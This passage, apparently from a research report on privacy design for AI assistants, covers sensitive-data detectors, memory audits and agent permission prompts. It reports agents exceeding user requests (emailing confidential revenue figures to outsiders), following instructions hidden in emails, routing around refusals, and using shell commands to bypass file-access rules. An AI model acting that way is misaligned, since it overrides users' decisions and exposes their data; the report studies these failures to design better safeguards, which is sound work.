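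That student then stopped anonymising details because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them. But the training setting only limits how the company later uses a message. The company still receives it, along with any Social Security number in it. A shortcut to this setting can therefore discourage users from removing sensitive details unless the interface explains the difference, for example with "This stops training. The company still receives your message."

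The wording of a setting also affects whether people use it. Another student said she would opt out of training, then read the description in the settings window and decided not to. The researchers had copied that description from ChatGPT, and they note that it emphasised the benefits of sharing without immediately mentioning the privacy risks. Both students who turned off memory were unsure what this would do.

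The shortcuts appeared every time the panel opened, and some students reopened the settings to check that nothing had changed. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest hiding or shrinking controls like these after the first time. A short status line, such as "Training: off", would save users from checking. The panel's privacy Q&A had much less effect than the shortcuts. Only two students opened it, and one of them read part of it.

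### How many warnings are correct

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false warnings, because most messages contain nothing sensitive. Suppose Ana sends 100 messages a day and three are sensitive. A detector that catches 90% of sensitive messages flags an average of 2.7 of them a day. If it also flags 5% of the 97 harmless messages, it adds 4.85 false warnings. Ana then sees an average of 7.55 warnings a day, of which about 36% are correct.

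| Harmless messages flagged | Correct warnings a day | False warnings a day | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 4.85 | 36% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 0.97 | 74% |
| 0.3% | 2.7 | 0.29 | 90% |

If the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, catching every sensitive message would raise the share of correct warnings only from 36% to 38%. To make warnings more believable, the designer has to reduce false alarms.

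The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, the confidence the detector needs before it flags something. But the detector then misses more sensitive messages. If cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% also lowered the catch rate from 90% to 70%, about 68% of warnings would be correct, but Ana would send about six sensitive messages a week without a warning instead of two. Few students looked for details that weren't flagged, so she probably wouldn't notice the sensitive details in those messages herself.

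False alarms also add up across data types. Suppose a detector looks for 12 types and wrongly finds each one in 1% of harmless messages. If each error occurs in a different message, the detector flags 12% of harmless messages, and fewer than one warning in five is correct. A designer should measure how often harmless messages trigger any warning, as well as the false-alarm rate for each type.

Rescriber's figure of 94% looks much better than this, but it comes from samples in a dataset built for testing privacy tools, where personal details are much more common than in ordinary material. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, used a language model to search 87,080 screens. The model flagged 1,916, and human reviewers confirmed personal information in 553 of them, or 29%. In a second search, of data that the websites sent in the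 background, only 148 of 1,958 flags were correct, or 8%. Most of the false alarms in that search came from public information such as company contact details, although the researchers had told the model to ignore it. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake whenever she pastes in a hotel's phone number.

Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, because detectors that do well on standard tests can still flag too much ordinary text. They also found doubtful labels in the tests. One dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A detector trained on such examples may learn to flag any similar code, including a hotel booking reference.

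People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Two students found the panel tedious when it kept stopping them over details they didn't consider sensitive, such as names, in one student's case. Rescriber's participants didn't much mind unnecessary flags and cared more about missed details. But they tried the tool for only an hour, on text that contained personal information, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their privacy concerns. Someone who sees several false warnings every day has more time to become habituated to them.

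### Choosing what to flag and how

A single threshold for every type of data would work badly because some types are much easier to recognise than others. An email address has a distinctive format, but a phone number can look like an order number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes running a detector on the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The researchers estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 77% of the detector's email matches were real, compared with 57% for internet (IP) addresses and 22% for phone numbers. Hsu and Berlin's rules accept an email address on its format alone but require supporting words, such as a mention of banking, to label a string of digits as a bank account number.

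The threshold should also depend on how much harm a disclosure would do. As a rough guide, the earlier rule for when to ask can be applied to two examples, supposing that an interruption costs $0.10 and the user acts on 60% of correct warnings. If disclosing a card number would cost $50, a warning is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.3% chance that the user wouldn't want to send it. If disclosing a name would cost $1, that chance has to be above 17%. Habituation and wrong refusals would raise both figures, but the detector should still be more certain before interrupting someone over a name than over a card number.

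The interface can underline low-risk details, as a spellchecker does, and let the user send the message without responding to a prompt. The table shows how this might work for Ana. The choices in it are judgments, and they would differ for someone hiding from a violent partner, for whom an address could be the most dangerous detail.

| Detail in the draft | When to flag it | What happens when Ana presses Enter |
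|---|---|---|
| Password or full card number | Even at moderate confidence | The message waits until she replaces it or chooses to send it |
| Passport or patient number | When nearby words support it | The message waits, with a placeholder ready |
| Diagnosis | When it appears to concern a private person | The message goes; an underline while she types offers a more general wording |
| Name or email address | When it doesn't appear to be public | The message goes; an underline while she types offers a placeholder |
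| Phone number | Only at high confidence, and not for businesses | The message goes; an underline while she types offers a placeholder |

The diagnosis is sensitive, but Ana is asking about it, so stopping her message would usually be pointless. Her name and patient number connect the diagnosis to her. Replacing them lets her get the same explanation while making it harder for anyone who later reads the conversation to tell whose diagnosis it is. She still isn't anonymous to the company if she is logged in.

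A long document may contain dozens of sensitive details, so users need a way to deal with them together. Each time the panel appeared, students who anonymised a type of detail used the same option for every instance of it, although they could have chosen an option for each instance separately. One button per type, such as "Replace all 6 names", would match what they did. The interface should still allow exceptions, because a task may depend on one of the names.

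Replacing everything at once works only if the resulting text still distinguishes between different people. The panel gave every name the same fake value, and some students stopped using that option when they realised this. Rescriber numbers its placeholders, so two people become [NAME1] and [NAME2]. It also has to recognise when two forms of a name refer to one person. In an early test, it replaced a name written one way but missed the same name written with a comma. The researchers fixed this in the GPT-4o version by adding a step, which they found too slow for the smaller model.

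Placeholders can also make the answer worse. When participants used Rescriber on a table of data, they replaced an average of 26 details, and a language model judged the content of answers slightly better when they were based on the original text. For emails and letters, there was little difference. An interface could therefore warn the user that replacing many entries in a table may affect the analysis, and make the original entries easy to restore.

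The buttons need plain labels. Four students couldn't tell the panel's options apart by their labels, "retracting", "faking" and "generalizing", and three at first thought the panel had already anonymised their text. One of the three had read the "Anonymize all" button as a description of what had happened. Showing the result, such as "4 March 1971 → 1971", before the user chooses would solve most of this confusion. After the change, the interface can show "Replaced 6 names" with an option to restore them.

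Finally, the interface should list what the detector doesn't check. For Ana, "Checked for names and ID numbers. Not checked: health, money or attached files." would be more useful than "This list may be incomplete", which applies equally to every message and gives her nothing to check. If the detector finds nothing, the same line can replace a green tick or "No issues detected". None of these studies tested such a specific statement, and Hadi Nezhad and colleagues call for research on what it should say and when to show it. To compare wordings, a designer could put a bank account number that the detector doesn't flag in a test document and count how many people remove it with each one.

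## Showing and correcting what the assistant remembers

Editing a draft reduces what the company receives, but anything Ana sends can reappear in later conversations if her assistant has a memory. The assistant may save that she is treated at a kidney clinic, keep this for months, mention it when she asks about restaurants, and retain copies when she tries to delete it. A control that helps at one of these stages may not help at another.

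| Moment | What can go wrong | What Ana needs |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | The assistant keeps a detail she mentioned for one task | A chance to refuse, or to undo it before the assistant uses it |
| Storing | The detail goes out of date, or belongs to someone else | A readable record that she can correct |
| Using | The detail turns up where it doesn't belong | A sign that a memory shaped the answer |
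| Deleting | The same detail survives somewhere else | A plain statement of what remains |

### Saved entries and inferred summaries

An assistant can store a memory as a separate entry, such as "Visits a kidney clinic every three months", or as part of a summary that software builds from many conversations. ChatGPT began saving entries in April 2024 and has since moved towards summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of its current system, explains the change: ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something, and many entries later went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and updates ChatGPT's memory of the user. The 2026 system builds on that process and can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore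 in July 2026" after the trip.

Summaries are harder to show than individual entries. An interface can display an entry in full, next to the message that led to it, but a sentence in a summary may draw on a dozen conversations without appearing in any of them. A summary may also include something the assistant inferred, such as kidney disease from Ana's low-salt meals and regular days off. Ana never typed that she has kidney disease, so she has no message to look for. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view that may not include every detail ChatGPT can draw on.

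Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, estimated how much of what assistants remember is hidden from users. They invented two people with unusual personal details, so that an assistant could know those details only from its memory. In June and July 2026 they told ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika the details in conversation, then questioned each assistant about them. On average, the memory that users can see held about 20% less than the assistants had stored. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used only two invented people, but users evidently can't assume that the memory they see is complete.

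Information in a summary is also harder to delete. ChatGPT wrote each old-style entry once, during a conversation, so deleting the entry removed that memory. If Ana deletes a sentence from a summary, the conversations it came from remain, and a process that keeps rereading them could infer the same thing again.

Some users also miss the precision of a list. One person in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* called the change disruptive because they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", not as casual personalisation. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list.

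### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Two audits in 2026 examined real records from the older system of entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain their data and then donated it. The records of 65 of them contained a total of 2,050 saved memories. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96% of memories without being asked. The search would miss requests worded differently, but these are unlikely to account for most of the 96%.

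The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, label the memories using definitions from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It found personal data in 28% of them and put 7% in the law's "special categories", which include health, religion and sexual orientation. 35% of participants had health information in memory. These shares are less certain than the 96% because when two researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%.

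A model judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased the user's own words, while 9% had weak support or none. For example, when someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant saved the memory "User likes Nirvana". Users could easily correct that, but only if they knew to check their list of memories.

The second audit, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), covered 7,051 memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. The researchers searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu for requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings. They found such requests before 4.64% of memories, so the system started the other 95.36%. The two audits agree closely despite covering different countries and languages, which makes this result solid for the older system.

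Their figures on sensitivity are harder to use. A language model classed 41% of the memories as health disclosures, but when it scored the same memories for risk, it gave 82% the lowest score, meant for memories with no personal health data. Much of the conflict probably comes from a category for age, gender or occupation mentioned in connection with health, which accounts for 62% of the supposed disclosures. A more cautious figure is the 3.6% of memories that received one of the two highest risk scores. Software had removed names and places from the histories before the analysis, which may have hidden some of the risk.

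Zaman and Hoque also noticed that ChatGPT recorded temporary complaints as lasting traits. In one example, which they disguised to protect the user, ChatGPT stored a question about a cough as a memory that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The statement may have been accurate that week, but it would mislead an assistant that used it a year later.

Both teams contrast the 95–96% with OpenAI's assurances that users control memory. But as Dash and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI's documentation also stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request. The sensitive memories conflict more clearly with OpenAI's help page for Your Year with ChatGPT, which stated that OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) contained special-category information. Even if all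 84 requests in that audit had concerned such information, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these memories without a request. GPT-4o's labelling errors could change that number, but probably not reduce it to zero.

The same help page promised that ChatGPT tells users when it saves a memory. When Zaman and Hoque tested this, the notification didn't always appear. OpenAI's main memory page now warns that memory can include sensitive information the user shares. The audits would be difficult to repeat on the new system because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, users' data exports no longer include their memories.

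### Controls in current assistants

Most assistants remember unless the user turns memory off. Jarin and colleagues list seven products with long-term memory, and only Mistral's has it off by default. Google confirms that Gemini's setting for learning from past chats is on by default.

In November 2026 Google added a Memory summary page to Gemini, where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reports that the page sorts these details into categories. Google officially offers it to paying adult users in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. Users can also set Gemini to delete their conversations automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, according to Popular Science's *How to get Gemini to remember (or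 forget) everything you've said*.

ChatGPT has a similar summary page, and may also show "Sources" below an answer. These are the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that helped to personalise the answer. The user can open them and correct or delete some. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show everything that shaped the answer. Shared links to a conversation also don't include the Sources. If Ana shares an answer that mentions her clinic, her friend will see the clinic but not where the detail came from.

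Users can keep a whole conversation out of memory with a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, point out that users have to choose this at the start. Ana might begin by asking about flights and mention the clinic only ten messages later, when it is too late to switch.

Deletion is the most confusing part. The table shows what several of ChatGPT's controls do, according to OpenAI's help page, but not whether they work as described.

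| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | The chat where the user said it, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any separate memory saved from it |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to it less | The original chat, file or email |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |
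| Turns memory off | Memory stops personalising answers | Past chats, which ChatGPT may learn from if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnects an app, such as Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to it | Conversations that already used its contents |

To remove a fact completely, the user has to find and delete it everywhere it appears. "Don't mention this again" is the option most likely to mislead, because a user who stops seeing a fact may reasonably conclude that the assistant has deleted it.

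### Whether to ask before saving

A "Remember this?" control on each message would let users decide before anything enters memory. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) discussed this idea while interviewing 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Disabled people have a lot to gain or lose from an assistant's memory. Seven of those interviewed liked that the assistant remembered information about their disability or body, because they no longer had to repeat it. For people who type slowly, this makes the assistant more accessible as well as more convenient.

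The same participants described the assistant using remembered details where they didn't belong. One had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. From then on, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's own. Dietary advice from one conversation also came up in response to a casual question about where to have dinner with a friend.

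Eight participants discussed the per-message control, and four declined it, each for a different reason. One couldn't say in advance when a fact would be relevant, another said they wouldn't notice whether the assistant had saved something, a third was happy with things as they were, and the fourth didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. Of the other four, one found the control helpful, but had learned only during the interview that assistants have memories. The other three asked for better-trained models, time limits, or a single button for each conversation.

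All five participants who discussed being able to see what the assistant stores, or where the information in an answer came from, liked the idea. One wanted the assistant to say that it was using something they had told it, and why. Another said they might share more personal information if they had more control, and might use an assistant more if they could see what it would save. A third called being able to see and delete memories "a safety net".

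These numbers are too small to show what most people want, and the interviewer suggested the designs herself. Taheri and colleagues only tentatively propose showing users when a memory shaped an answer, because only one participant asked for it. The objection about relevance is persuasive regardless of how many people raised it. When Ana mentions her clinic while moving an appointment, she can't foresee every later conversation in which the fact would be useful or embarrassing, but she can judge this much more easily when the fact comes up.

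But waiting until a memory appears in an answer isn't enough for the most sensitive facts, because by then someone else may be looking at the screen, or an agent may already have put the fact in an email. In a trial by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini disclosed to an email's recipient 31.9% of the stored details they tested. There is still a case for asking users before saving such facts, as long as the assistant rarely asks.

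### Using a memory without announcing it

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play. They interviewed eight of them specifically about memory. Some disliked it when a companion announced that it remembered something. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" because it simply continued a shared activity. Another liked it when a character repeated a familiar gesture without mentioning the earlier occasion.

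Companions could also bring up accurate memories at the wrong time. Two days after one user had felt low, her companion asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke. When another user asked for an iced drink, the companion gave an old preference more weight than the new request and reminded the user not to have anything cold.

One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others put more emphasis on being able to inspect, correct and delete what it kept. Guo and colleagues note that people could want both, and that nobody argued against being asked. They distinguish between permission to keep information, to use it in a particular situation and to mention it openly. Their method, Reconsider, has the model check whether a memory is still valid, whether the user has set a boundary, whether the memory adds anything, whether it suits the moment and how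 much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

Two language models compared replies written with and without Reconsider in 80 invented scenarios. They preferred the replies written with it by a net 15 and 23 percentage points, but the advantage was unclear when GPT or Claude wrote the replies. No users judged the replies, so the experiment supports the list of options more than the way of choosing among them.

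These users seem to want the opposite of what the participant in the disability study wanted, which was an explanation whenever a memory came up. An interface can serve both by showing memory use outside the text of the assistant's answer. For example, the assistant can recommend a restaurant with low-salt dishes without saying that it remembers Ana's diet, while a small "Used 1 memory" label below the answer opens to show which one. ChatGPT's Sources already work roughly like this. In a role-play, where even a label might spoil the effect, the user could hide it and check the record afterwards.

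### A memory design for Ana's assistant

Records from the first audit show that a designer could avoid most questions by having the assistant ask only about special-category information. The 65 people with saved memories had an average of about 32 each. Asking about every memory would have meant one question for every 11 messages in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something. Asking only about special-category information would have meant about two questions per person in total, or one for every 160 messages in those conversations. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 5% of the other memories, the average would still be below four questions per person. Asking about all personal data would raise it to about nine.

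Ana's assistant should therefore ask permission to remember something only when it falls into a sensitive category and, as with other optional requests, treat no reply as a no. The question "Remember that you visit the clinic every three months?" can appear below the answer without interrupting her work. Asking first is stricter than the indicator with a delete button suggested earlier for the same event, because summaries make deletion less reliable.

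For ordinary facts, the assistant can save them first and then show a short notice. Zaman and Hoque propose a line in the conversation that reads "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. They intended this for health details, but it works better for something like a preference for aisle seats, where missing the notice does no harm. When a background process creates memories after the conversation ends, the assistant can list the changes when Ana next opens it, and hold back any new sensitive inference until she confirms it.

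Ana may disagree with the designer about what is sensitive. Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about things they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, are missing from the usual legal lists of sensitive data. The researchers then built FENCE, which lets users choose categories once and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory, allowing exceptions case by case. Fifteen people who tried it found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, though all of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. Because FENCE excludes the whole conversation, the assistant would not remember Ana's seat preference or her clinic visits. Blocking only individual facts would exclude less useful information, but the assistant would store more of the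 sensitive facts that the detector misses.

Each memory also needs a context and often an end date. One participant in the disability study kept separate accounts and personas for work, private life and a hobby, because untangling mixed-up memories took more effort than repeating instructions. ChatGPT's project-only memory provides some of this separation by confining what it remembers to one project. Taheri and colleagues recommend that the system keep a fact in its original context unless the user allows wider use. Another of their participants wanted to tell the assistant to forget a project's details once it was finished. The table applies these ideas to Ana, using time limits that are untested judgments.

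| Fact | When the assistant learns it | Where it may use it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers aisle seats | Saves it and shows an undo button | Travel | When she changes it |
| Her passport number | Asks | Travel bookings, after showing her the recipient | When the passport does |
| She visits a kidney clinic every three months | Asks, and doesn't save it without a yes | Her own scheduling, but never text for other people | After a year, unless she renews it |
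| She has had a cough this week | Doesn't save it | This conversation | At the end of the conversation |
| A friend is ill | Doesn't save it | This conversation | At the end of the conversation |

When a memory shapes an answer, the label below the answer should offer "Not here" and "Forget this". With "Not here", a user could keep her diet out of questions about dinner with friends while still letting the assistant use it for meal planning, and she wouldn't have to predict such cases. For an email or a form, the assistant has to show the memory in the draft, before it sends anything.

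Ana needs one page that lists everything the assistant can use, grouped by context, with the source and expiry date of each item. It should mark anything the assistant inferred, so that she can confirm or reject it. It should also mark anything that may concern another person. When she selects "Forget this", the assistant should find the chats and files that contain the same fact and offer to delete them too. If she keeps them, the page can show "Removed from memory. Still in two chats and the clinic's letter."

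## Writing a permission request people can judge

Ana can correct her assistant's memory at leisure, but some disclosures need a decision from her on the spot. Two events in her errand still call for a prompt: paying for the flight and sending her passport number, and answering the email that asks for a photo of her passport. Suppose the assistant handled the first one like this:

```
Allow travel_api.post_form?
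post_form --target pax/v2 --data @profile.json --pay default
[Allow]   [Always allow post_form]   [Deny]
```

The first line names a tool, and the second is the command the assistant would run. The command would send an airline a whole file of Ana's saved details, including her clinic visits, and charge her usual card. Ana can't see the price, the airline or what the file contains. To judge the request, she needs to know what data the assistant would send, to whom and why, what would happen next, whether she could undo it and how long her permission would last.

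| Part | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Allow travel_api.post_form? | Pay Example Air $240 and send it your passport number? |
| Data | profile.json | Your name, date of birth and passport number |
| Recipient | pax/v2 | Example Air |
| Purpose | None | To issue your ticket to Lisbon, 12–15 May |
| What follows | "pay default" | Charges your card ending 4417 today |
| Undo | None | Full refund if you cancel by midnight. You can't take back your passport number. |
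| Duration | Once, or always for this tool | This booking only |
| Buttons | Allow, Always allow, Deny | Pay and send, Change something, Don't book |

### What each change does

The headline has to state the part Ana is most likely to object to, because she may read nothing else. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they skim them. About a third said they check which file a request names, and a quarter said they look at the command or title. These are self-reports, so people probably read less thoroughly than they say.

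Listing the data shows that the command sends the whole file, though the airline needs only three details. The designer has to fix the command before describing it. Otherwise, Ana would get an accurate description of a disclosure that shouldn't happen.

The request should name the recipient as an organisation Ana recognises, not the tool that passes the data along. If the assistant can't confirm who the recipient is, as with the email that seems to come from her hotel, the request should show the sender's address and state that the assistant couldn't verify it.

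The purpose lets Ana compare the request with what she asked for. Of the practitioners, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more closely. But the purpose is the least reliable part of the request, because it is the agent's own account of what it is doing. An agent that has misread the task, or followed instructions that someone hid in an email, can still give a plausible reason. The interface should therefore take the data, recipient and price directly from the tool call, and show Ana's original instruction beside the agent's reason.

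The lines about consequences and undoing match how practitioners already decide. In the interviews, they considered what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. One was wary of letting an agent delete anything and relied on backups to recover from mistakes. In the survey, 69.2% were less likely to grant permission to delete files. The same command may delete a file's only copy or one that has a backup, and approving it is a very different decision in each case. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how.

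They didn't test such a prompt. Promising an undo could make people less careful, so the promise has to be true of everything in the request. Ana can get her $240 back but can't undo sharing her passport number, so the rewritten version treats them separately.

A reassuring label such as "read-only" can also hide a disclosure. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, presumably because reading a file can't damage it. Yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and an agent gets that data by reading it. Reading a file can also send its contents off the user's computer. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that when Cowork, the company's agent for office work, opens a file on a user's computer, Anthropic's servers process the contents. Someone could approve "Read the folder Documents?" without realising that this sends the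 clinic's letter to another company. "Open the clinic's letter and send its text to the assistant's maker?" would make the disclosure clear.

### Commands that hide their effects

Writing a clear request is harder when the software doesn't know what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative requests in 31, with six involving both.

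Zhong and colleagues give an example from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked the user to approve a script of several commands, including a check that the file existed and a search for the new word. The user could also choose not to be asked again about "sed -i", a command that can edit text in any file. The script would only change one word, so the request could have read "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' in the file foo?"

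Translating a command into plain English doesn't always help. "python3 setup.py" would become "Run the setup program", which leaves out what the program will read, change or send.

The reports don't measure how often unclear requests lead to harm, because people seldom complain publicly about a prompt that worked. They also suggest that better wording can only help so much, since people who have turned prompts off won't see it. Clearer requests might have kept some people from turning prompts off, but the counts alone can't establish that.

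The researchers' own system, YoloFS, observes what happens to files instead of interpreting commands. It lets the agent run a command but stores the changes separately from the user's real files. The user then sees a list of what the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS interrupts only when a command tries to open a file that the access rules don't yet cover, and the request names that file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to step in less.

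This makes the request accurate, but people may still not understand it. One of the paper's examples, "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", is little help to someone who doesn't know that the file holds a secret key for logging in to other computers. "Let this program read the key to your other computers?" would be better. The method also works only for changes the software can hold back, such as an edit to a file, and not for a passport number that has already reached an airline.

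### Once, for this task, always or within limits

The duration and scope of a permission determine how many later disclosures one click covers. Four kinds of choice are common or possible.

| Choice | What Ana might allow | Where it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Send her passport number for this booking | Rare or serious disclosures | Too many prompts if the need keeps recurring |
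| For this task | Read her calendar while arranging the Lisbon trip | Several steps towards one goal | Nobody has defined when the task ends |
| Always | Use the calendar tool whenever the assistant wants | Frequent, harmless actions | It covers data and recipients she never considered |
| Within limits | Send her patient number to the clinic, to move appointments, until December | Repeated disclosures to one recipient | She has to understand the limits |

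"Always" is risky mainly because it usually applies to a whole tool, and one tool can do many things. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to create a calendar event. The user typically has to grant it access to the whole calendar, which also lets it read and change other events. If asked to "find room" for a meeting, the agent might then delete an existing one.

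Their alternative defines each permission as a resource paired with an action. Ana could allow the assistant to create events on 20 May without letting it read her other appointments or delete anything. If the assistant then tried to open June, the software would check that action against what she had granted and block it because June wasn't included. Even a permission this narrow can reveal more than it seems to. An agent that may read only this week's events can learn about next week's if one of this week's is labelled "weekly".

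Permissions also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions keep widening what an agent may do. It reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none with a principled way to both widen and narrow permissions. An expiry date is one simple remedy. If Ana's permission for the Lisbon trip ends on 15 May, she doesn't have to remember to withdraw it.

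A permission's limit can be a condition instead of a date. For example, Muse could have offered Matt Robb the option "Share my address after I confirm the buyer and time" alongside "Share it this once".

### Conleash and bounded choices

Most people won't write conditions like these themselves, so the software has to suggest them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers limits as ready-made choices. It handles each tool call in four steps.

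1. It classifies the call by where the data comes from, where it will go, how sensitive it is and what the call does, such as reading or deleting.
2. It compares the call with the user's earlier permissions. The call goes ahead without a prompt only if an earlier permission covers it on all four counts, and on any specific file or recipient that the permission names.
3. If no permission covers the call, the user chooses among narrower and wider options. For a search of a sales folder, these might be one file or the whole folder.
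4. It saves the choice and applies it to later calls.

If the user allows searches in the sales folder, a second search there needs no prompt, but a search of the entire home folder does. An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would allow both searches. For an email with an attachment, Conleash's options limit which files the agent may attach and who it may send them to, so permission to send a customer a brochure doesn't extend to a tax return.

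Li and colleagues tested Conleash with 16 people recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, nine of whom used AI agents daily. Each participant answered permission requests from replayed recordings of agents at work, using Conleash for three tasks and ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow" buttons for three others. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond what the user had asked. In one, it sent a project update to the right company and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

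Conleash let 41.9% of tool calls through because an earlier choice already covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. Their median confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended was 5 out of 5 with Conleash and 3 with the ordinary buttons. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

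Sixteen people can't show much about everyone else. They weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 15 out of 16 would be compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%. They also used the system for less than an hour, with a researcher on a video call. That is too short to show whether they would stop paying attention to the options or start choosing the widest one to avoid further prompts.

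The 41.9% figure also depends on the tasks. An agent that keeps reading files in one folder can reuse a permission many times. Ana's assistant sends different details to an airline, a hotel and a clinic, so an earlier choice would seldom cover the next disclosure. A permission can also be reused even if the original decision was unsound. The published results don't include how often participants refused the agents' unrequested actions under each design, which would be the most direct evidence of protection.

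However, the study gives some support for replacing "always allow". Afterwards, the researchers told participants about four situations in which that choice led to something the user hadn't intended. In each case, most participants said they hadn't expected the outcome, and the median level of concern was the highest possible.

Bounded choices also bring back some of the prompts that "always allow" removes. In recordings of 50 real work sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues counted 291 tool calls that went beyond an earlier permission. Conleash detected 278 of them, or more than five per session. An "always allow" setting for the whole tool would have detected none. The researchers used Conleash's own categories to decide what counted as going beyond a permission, which favours their system. Users also would not have objected to every such call.

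Conleash relies on a language model to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average and can produce mistakes. It also doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today", which Ana would need for her trip. Her options would also have to name people and documents instead of folder paths.

### What a refusal covers

A request should make the consequences of refusing as clear as those of approving. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' interviews refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal.

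When a user refuses a request, agents often look for another way to do the task, which can be helpful. If Ana won't let her assistant search her mailbox for an appointment number, she may be happy for it to ask the clinic instead. But if she refuses to share her passport number with a hotel, she doesn't want the assistant to send a photo of the passport. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

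For the hotel's email, the buttons could read "Don't send this photo" and "Don't give this hotel my passport details in any form". Under each button, a short line could describe what the assistant will do next, such as "I'll ask the hotel whether you can show your passport at check-in".

The software must then apply Ana's refusal to the information, whichever tool the agent tries, and not only to the attachment button. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, rules on an agent's built-in file tools didn't cover the commands it could run instead, so an agent that couldn't open a file with its normal reading tool could display it with a command.

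### Requests in five commercial agents

These choices are far from standard practice in current products. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents. They created new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked each agent to do ordinary tasks under every available setting. They then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent still had access.

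| Agent | How users controlled it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approved each action that a permission covered | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Could not set permissions for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely |
| Codex | Approved actions, or turned on automated review | The review setting applied to every tool in a session |
| Claude, chat | Chose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | "Needs approval" did not always lead to a request |
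| Claude Cowork | Approved access to folders and the deletion of files | No way to withdraw a permission within the app |

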